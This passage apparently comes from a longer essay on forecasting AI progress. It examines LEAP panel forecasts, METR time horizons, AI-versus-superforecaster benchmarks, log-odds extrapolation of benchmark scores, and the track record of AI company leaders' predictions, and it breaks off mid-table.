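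The time-horizon forecast is the easiest to analyze. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so reaching the forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December would take 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months. That matched METR's long-run trend, but time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the record would have reached roughly 6.4 hours, close to the 6 hours Todd had predicted.

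Before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over 3 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record only covers models that METR has tested, so its doubling in three weeks overstates how fast AI progressed. The panellists' starting point was partly out of date when they answered.

They also seem to have expected a slowdown. Respondents to the same survey forecast when AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median superforecaster gave even odds of AI reaching that level by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The superforecasters were closest to the trend, although their AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament had been less accurate than the experts'.

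Todd predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, but now thinks this may have been too optimistic. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one.

Panellists have slightly raised their expectations of AI's impact since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. A forecaster can reasonably change a benchmark forecast a lot and a social impact forecast only a little, because high test scores are only indirect evidence of how AI will affect society.

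### A vote share reported as a probability

Measurement could not settle some of the panel's questions. In one of its first surveys, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality in December 2030. On average, the experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

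The institute first reported this as a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario. In November 2025, readers pointed out that a panellist in 2030 might choose the rapid scenario because it is the closest of the three, even if AI still can't write a good novel. They also pointed out that the percentage of people who will vote for something is different from the probability that it will happen.

Suppose one forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that progress will clearly fall short of the rapid scenario and a 20% chance that it will clearly match it. The forecaster expects 5% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario in the first case and 95% in the second, so the average share is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%. Another forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to see it as rapid. Both answer 23%, although only the first thinks rapid progress is possible.

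The institute reworded its report and now describes the 23% figure as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Early summaries of LEAP that quote "23%" may be based on the previous wording.

A 2026 question from the Forecasting Research Institute avoids the second problem by asking for the probability of a yes-or-no event, though the panel is still the judge. The event is that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. If the panel does reach this agreement, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

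### How wide a range should be

A forecaster can predict a quantity with a range instead of a single number. A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the answer, so the answer should fall outside a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals about one time in ten.

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited readers to predict what AI would be able to do. Carlini noted that many people with very confident opinions about AI's future would have been just as confident, and wrong, five years earlier. This kind of overconfidence leads to prediction intervals that are too narrow.

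Todd reports that three of five LEAP forecasts fell within the stated interval. If these were 90% intervals on unrelated questions, two or more misses would happen about 8% of the time. Both misses were forecasts of much slower progress than occurred, which is more revealing than the number of misses. Widening the intervals on both sides would have helped, but raising the central estimates would have helped more.

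It makes sense to set a forecast's range by multiplying and dividing when the quantity grows by doubling. A forecast of 3.4 hours plus or minus one hour allows for only a little over a third of a doubling more than expected. Halving and doubling 3.4 hours gives a range of 1.7 to 6.8 hours, which includes both METR's slower trend and its faster one.

### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters have also predicted how soon AI would match them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* cites a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. As of early 2026, LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

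ForecastBench, which the institute runs, has 500 questions in each round. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from data series such as share prices.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them.

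Two forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable without being equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. Only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have resolved. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as favourable to one side 41% of the time. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

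Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams are more accurate than individuals and good forecasters update on news. This is a fair criticism. The institute has to estimate how the 2024 forecasters would have done on 2026 questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

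Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgement about novel events. One of its examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can answer largely from climate data.

Another objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus examined this using an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50:

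| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Ordinary models got nearly all of their score from the market price, and would have done better by submitting it unchanged. Cassi's system scored well above what copying the price would have scored, so copying can't fully explain its result. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

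With Dominus' correction for running 527 tests, neither Cassi's system nor the superforecasters clearly beat the price. But the institute and Good Judgment had singled them out before this analysis, which is a reason to judge them without the correction. Without it, both beat the price by more than chance would usually produce.

### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments avoid comparing bots with old human forecasts, because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their performance on a separate set of questions. On yes-or-no questions, it takes the median of these bots' forecasts and the median of forecasts from ten professionals with strong records. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a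 half and can't see the professionals' answers.

On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by the professionals' probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores since the series began:

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
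| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened, for example 65% instead of 80%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to a difference of about 0.3%. The professionals were still ahead in summer 2026, but by so little that the result is no evidence of which team was better.

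One of Good Judgment's arguments is now out of date. In July 2026 it pointed out that Metaculus' professionals had won every season by a large margin, but in the spring results, which Metaculus published in September, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Individual professionals have kept more of an advantage. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. Making the bot team larger didn't help, as the ten best bots together almost matched the professionals in the summer, while all 274 together scored −12.08. Combining forecasts helped a great deal in the 2022 tournament, but the organisers had recruited those forecasters for their skill or knowledge. Taking the median forecast of many weak bots doesn't have the same effect, especially if they run on similar models and make similar mistakes.

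Leaderboards from open contests need more care, because many people answer only a few questions and a rank among all entrants can therefore overstate a forecaster's skill. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus' summer cup on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one of Metaculus' own simple bots, which placed 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring cup, or in the top 3%. Against the 54 people who had answered most of the questions, it was still 33rd, which put it in the bottom half.

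A forecaster can now reasonably ask a good AI system for a probability on an ordinary question about next year, but the same isn't true for questions about AI itself.

### Why good forecasters underestimated AI

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a forecasting anomaly because the methods that work in other fields seem to fail for AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

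Forecasting platforms are usually much better than this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the researchers found consistent errors in some very important areas.

Some of the experts Alexander consulted think there is no anomaly. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and people notice when they do. The misses are also linked, so one period of unexpectedly fast progress can look like ten separate surprises, and even an honest forecaster can't avoid this.

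This view explains a single bad year better than a run of them. Forecasters who have learned from one surprise should be as likely to overestimate the next year's progress as to underestimate it. Yet participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress, as did most LEAP panellists in 2025, and the median time-horizon forecast from spring 2026 was nearly overtaken within weeks. If each forecast had an even chance of being too low, all three would be too low one time in eight, or all four one time in sixteen if the Millennium Prize forecast is included. However, Todd and Alexander were both writing about underestimates, and forecasts that were about right, such as those on employment, attract less attention. The evidence favours a real bias towards underestimating AI capabilities, but doesn't settle the matter.

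One possible cause is that people who do well in tournaments learn to stay close to the status quo, which usually works because most things change slowly. This would explain why the 2022 superforecasters' predictions were further from the outcomes than the experts' on AI but closer on climate technology. It could also explain why AI forecasting systems share the bias, since Metaculus, for example, instructs its own bots to favour the status quo.

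The 5% forecast for 2026 is consistent with another kind of caution, which is to accept a long-run forecast without taking a view on timing. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year. But the chance was unlikely to be the same every year while AI's scores on hard mathematics were rising from 40% to over 90%.

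Lack of knowledge about AI probably matters too, but it can't be the main cause. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament were more accurate than the superforecasters but still gave the four outcomes an average probability of only 25%. In AI Impacts' surveys, published AI researchers erred in the same direction.

Todd knew the field well and expected trends to continue, but still underestimated how fast AI would progress. One reason was that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. This was sensible because short bursts of progress often fade, but such a forecast is almost certain to miss if either trend continues, and the faster one did. The median time-horizon forecast in LEAP fits this explanation, since it matches the older, slower trend.

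Todd's other mistake was about scale. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every half-year gives a forecast of 8% after another year, while continuing to double gives 16%. A score can't keep doubling all the way to 100%, so it is safer to extrapolate the odds of solving a problem. Doubling the odds takes a score from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67% and from 80% to 89%.

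| Method | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 points | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Double the odds | 2% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 14% | 24.6% |

The two methods agree for the first six months, which is why the mistake is hard to notice early in a benchmark's life.

Neither correction would have been enough for the Millennium Prize Problem forecast. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027, partly on the reasonable belief that solving hard problems with known answers was far from having new ideas. Armstrong and colleagues had treated famous unsolved problems as the standard example of milestones that nobody can date, because solving them takes an unexpected insight. Rising benchmark scores were evidence that AI was getting better at mathematics, but not of how much better it had to become to solve such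 a problem.

Forecasters who correct for this bias by moving every date earlier, including those for jobs and laws, could easily replace one error with another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them by taking steady trends on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Their predictions about politics and culture were worse because those subjects offer few such trends. LEAP's results support the same caution, because its panellists expected too little from AI on mathematics tests but were right to expect little change in employment.

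## Papers and benchmark results

Steady trends are easiest to find in benchmarks with several published scores. Forecasting from those scores takes five steps: reading the test conditions, finding the earlier scores, choosing a curve, extending it to the date in the question, and allowing for a ceiling on the score.

A forecaster can plot two scores on the same curve only if the testers used the same methods and tasks. OpenAI's own tests gave its o3 model about 25% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, never measured more than 18.7% for it. A forecaster who joins OpenAI's figure to a later one from Epoch will underestimate the pace of progress. The makers of OSWorld, a test of simple computer work such as adding page numbers to a document, changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web data, which can also change.

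The forecaster needs the best score at each earlier date, since questions are usually about the top score. It takes more than two of these scores to check whether a straight line fits the trend.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

If a system's ability rises steadily, its benchmark score rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off, because the tasks vary in difficulty. While the system is weak, nearly all the tasks are far beyond it, so an improvement adds few points. Later, many tasks are close to the limit of what it can do, and the same improvement adds many points. Near the end, only the hardest tasks remain, so the gains shrink again.

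A standard model from the theory of testing puts this into a formula. If a is the system's ability, d is a task's difficulty and p is the probability of success, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

The left side is the log-odds of success. As a rises steadily, p follows an S-curve while the log-odds rise in a straight line. The same small gain in ability adds about 13 times as many points to a score of 50% as to a score of 2%. A real benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, which stretches the S-curve, but the log-odds usually still follow a straight line more closely than the raw score does.

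This is why a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 19%:

| Score | Odds | Log-odds | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | −3.89 | |
| 4% | 0.042 | −3.18 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 | |
| 19% | 0.235 | −1.45 | 0.75 |

The right scale doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In the office-work example, a straight line through the GDPval scores predicted about 63% for late April 2026, when OpenAI published 84.9%. A straight line through the log-odds would have predicted 67%, still far too low, because the pace of progress had more than doubled, from 0.116 to 0.26 a month in log-odds.

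Many benchmarks also have a ceiling below 100% because some of their questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real problems in software projects. Epoch estimates the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, and all the models it has tested have together solved only 87% of the problems. For a score p and a ceiling c, the forecaster can extrapolate ln(p / (c − p)) instead of the ordinary log-odds. The best score on this benchmark was 55% in late 2024 and 71.7% after o3. Two more increases of the same size in ln(p / (c − p)) would bring the score to 92% with a ceiling of 100%, but only 86% with a ceiling of 90%.

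A benchmark's maximum score limits the results a forecaster can sensibly predict, even when the score isn't a percentage. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, gives 0 to the starting code and 1 to a human expert's solution. The highest possible scores on the seven problems average 1.82, yet some people forecast a higher result for 2025.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that equal steps on any available scale do not represent equal gains in capability. This is a strong objection to claims that AI has become twice as capable, but it matters less for predicting next year's score, which requires only a scale on which past progress has been fairly steady.

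### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest tested this kind of forecasting by asking 421 people to predict where five benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. The forecasters expected much faster progress than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, and half of them thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

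The last column converts each score into odds, starting from o3's result where there was one, and shows how many times the odds rose.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Rise in odds: forecast / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 2.9 / 1.7 |
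| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 3.0 / 8.5 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 4.6 / 8.2 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 2.1 / 2.2 |

Only the Cybench forecast looks badly wrong in percentage points, but the forecasts for SWE-bench and OSWorld look worse in log-odds. On SWE-bench, respondents expected a log-odds gain of 1.06, about twice the actual gain of 0.51.

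The forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck, because its final figure came from errors in opposite directions. The median was about 30% below the eventual score before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% too high afterwards. Epoch's analyst had more information but did worse. In May 2025 the analyst expected a score clearly above 50%, and thought 75% reasonable because about three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor guide to whether AI could solve it, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

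A few dozen respondents explained their answers. On Cybench, many described how hard the tasks were without extending the trend in scores. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench, respondents argued that companies were training hard for the test and that scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of the S-curve. Epoch agrees with these arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%. On OSWorld, the pessimists thought the tasks required good vision, which models lacked, but a system can do many of them without visual input from the screen.

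Some respondents also started from an old number, because the survey first gave 55% as the best SWE-bench score and the organisers corrected this only several weeks later. The low figure should have lowered their forecasts, so without it the median would probably have been even further above the outcome.

Respondents were better at judging their own uncertainty. Between 111 and 149 people per question gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the outcome (81% on average), but only 58% did on AI companies' revenue.

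People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected them later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy couldn't show which group was right about the long term, because forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean.

### Revenue, public concern and biological risk

Respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated baseline. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the combined total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times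 the starting figure. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, which is still well short because revenue grew almost fivefold.

But the forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. The actual figure was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to get much more attention.

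The survey also asked whether the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models would rise. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, the ability of a model to act without human control. The respondents gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from "medium" to "high". All three levels rose. Answering 50% to all three questions would have earned a slightly better Brier score, 0.25 instead of 0.26.

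Many respondents focused on whether AI could invent a truly new biological threat. They argued that it would struggle to, and Epoch thinks they were right. But under OpenAI's criteria, a model could also be rated "high" for meeting an easier condition, which was giving someone with basic training meaningful help to create a threat. GPT‑5.2 seems to have met that condition.

A fourth question, about persuasion, had a median of 40%. OpenAI removed this category from its framework in April 2025, so the organisers voided the question. A question that relies on a company's own label needs a fallback in case the company drops it, such as a named outside test of the same ability.

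### METR's time horizon

Models reach the ceiling of most benchmarks within a few years, and forecasters have to start again with new ones. METR's time horizon partly avoids this problem by converting success on tasks into a length of time, which has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes.

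METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

This is the same model as before, with difficulty replaced by the human time t. A better system has a higher α, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p equals one half. With β = 0.6, for example, a system would have a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

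The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a 50% success rate can hide a lot of variation between tasks. GPT‑5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A forecaster who extends the trend has to choose which years to measure it over. METR (2026) gave three doubling times. The last column applies each of them to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

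| Trend measured | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT‑6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the trend since 2023 gave the closest prediction, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

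People who knew the data well still predicted too slow a trend. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* found that AI's horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year and every 210 days over the longer run. It predicted a doubling time of 170 days from then on, partly because the recent speed-up might have been a single jump when o3 came out. At that rate, AI would reach a horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028. According to Faisal, the horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months, which would bring it to two weeks in the first half of 2027.

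In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). This was above the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so a large part of the growth expected for the year had already happened. LEAP's panellists similarly underestimated the time horizon at an 80% success rate.

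METR's original extrapolation has done better. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) predicted that in under five years AI agents would independently complete a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks. Less than two years later, AI has reached the lower end of that range on METR's tasks.

### Why the time horizon is getting harder to measure

To find the task length at which an AI system fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the system fails. In January 2026, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task set as nearly saturated.

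With so few long tasks, the estimates became very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. METR has warned since May that estimates above 16 hours from this task set are unreliable. Longer tasks are also expensive to make, because someone qualified has to spend a week or more on a single attempt and may fail.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT‑4 fell by 57% and that of GPT‑5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same.

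Reanalyses of METR's data suggest that forecasters can trust the growth rate more than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate could be wrong if, for example, METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

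Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT‑4's horizon was about 4 minutes, which is in the easier range, so some of the growth after it may reflect easy gains. The trend has continued well beyond 30 minutes, which is better evidence of steady progress.

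*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, for instance, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

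### From test scores to use

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work because they come with complete instructions and a program checks the answers. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the project well. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and scored much lower when people judged their work as a whole than when programs checked it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor quality or breaking project conventions.

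Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam put the trend's 80% time horizon for September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes).

The size of this gap is uncertain. The 26.7 hours came from converting another index of AI ability into METR's units, and the highest 80% horizon METR had published by May was just over 3 hours, which is still about 15 times as long as 12 minutes. Some of the difference could also come from staff giving AI tasks that nobody could have completed as described, a criticism Naam discusses. The evidence still points to a large gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a gap in the same direction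 in a smaller test, where six models tried real tasks from Epoch's work and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Contamination can widen the gap between a model's benchmark score and its ability. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in the training data, the model may reproduce the answers without solving the problems. A model that can solve 40% of a test and has memorised a random tenth of the answers will score about 46%. As more of the answers spread online, scores can keep rising without any gain in ability. Some researchers keep their tasks secret for this reason.

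Companies also train models with particular tests in mind. Epoch notes that some people's job is to raise SWE-bench scores, and that Anthropic often puts this benchmark first when it announces a model. This effort makes a high score more likely, but a forecaster predicting whether software firms will need fewer programmers should give a score achieved this way a lower likelihood ratio.

A benchmark result that everyone already expects also has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI experts and ten superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029. The superforecasters' median was 8%. It would rise to 18% if AI beat people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median would hardly move from 20%. Both groups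 thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many of them expected that by 2027 anyway.

The most direct evidence about use comes from timing people as they work with AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned models. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one well-defined task, and it compared the models only with each other, so it can't show how much either helps over working without AI.

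METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth outside software, in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but very different time horizons. Forecasters can therefore apply software's growth rate to other kinds of work more safely than its current time horizon.

### Predicting results before the experiment

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested how well AI systems can predict which research ideas will work. The researchers gave models descriptions of two competing ideas and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could search for related papers. The researchers also tested models on unpublished projects, because a model that has already read a published result can seem to predict it.

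Knowledge of similar experiments seems to help a great deal in predicting the results of new ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of experiments from nine research settings. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between their predicted ranking and the real one by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These lessons could help more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning. When models used the lessons to choose which experiments to run, the best result improved by 15.8%, or by 11.6% with lessons from other settings. This gives human forecasters a reason to look up how similar methods have performed before judging a new one.

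*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI with people at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. 20 models and 24 human experts worked on the same eight research problems, with 40 hours on one chip for each attempt. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' best scores with 2.3 times less computing time, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. The problems all gave quick, clear feedback, which is rarer in real research.

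Jaffe and Sherburn's results also show how much a trend can depend on the measure. The best models' advantage, measured in computing time saved, has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores on the same problems have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason for the difference is that progress slows towards the end of a long run, so a slightly better model can reach an expert's final score many hours sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend, which does not appear in the final scores, into a published forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

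## Company announcements, strategy and talks

Leaders of AI companies see new models months before outsiders can test them, so their forecasts may draw on information missing from published benchmarks. They also use forecasts to raise money, hire staff and influence governments. Nobody keeps a complete record of their predictions, and most of the evidence about their accuracy comes from a few famous statements.

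### Which predictions people remember

Company leaders can seem less accurate than they are because their failed boasts make better stories than their successful predictions. Suppose they make 100 dated predictions and half come true. If people remember 40% of the failures and 10% of the successes, they remember 20 failures and 5 successes, so the leaders seem to be right 20% of the time.

The record in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) happens to match that figure. The site logs what its editors call the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its eleven predictions had settled, and one of those had come true. The four that failed came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The one that came true was one side of a bet between two researchers about the Mathematical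 Olympiad. Even if the editors had chosen the predictions at random, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 72%.

*2025 in AI predictions* includes a wider range of predictions, some of which few people would remember. For example, the journalist Kevin Roose expected that, probably in 2026 or 2027, at least one AI company would claim to have built AGI, a prediction that a press release alone could fulfil.

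The cases below show how predictions go wrong. Sometimes AI can't do what the speaker expected, sometimes it can but few people use it that way, and sometimes the prediction is worded too loosely for anyone to tell whether it came true. These cases are famous too, so they can't show how often leaders are right.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026.

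AI Forecast Ledger marks the 90% prediction as a miss. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, reached the same verdict but called the situation somewhat complicated, because AI was probably already writing most of the code Anthropic's engineers committed. In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

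"The code" could mean all the code in the world or only the code at AI companies. The percentage also depends on which lines count. Suppose a team commits 100 lines to its product, 60 of them written by AI, and AI writes another 400 lines of scripts that the team uses once and deletes. AI wrote 60% of the committed code, but 92% of all the code including the deleted scripts.

The prediction was wrong if it was about programmers everywhere, because too few of them had adopted AI. If it was about Anthropic, the result depends on the wording. Even if the prediction came true, engineers might not have become much faster. When AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, employees estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster. A question about how much faster engineers work would have been harder to settle but much more informative.

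### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI", its term for AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood knew of no other AI company with an official date for anything like AGI, and gave Anthropic some credit for publishing one.

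How confident the company was depends on which document one reads:

| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
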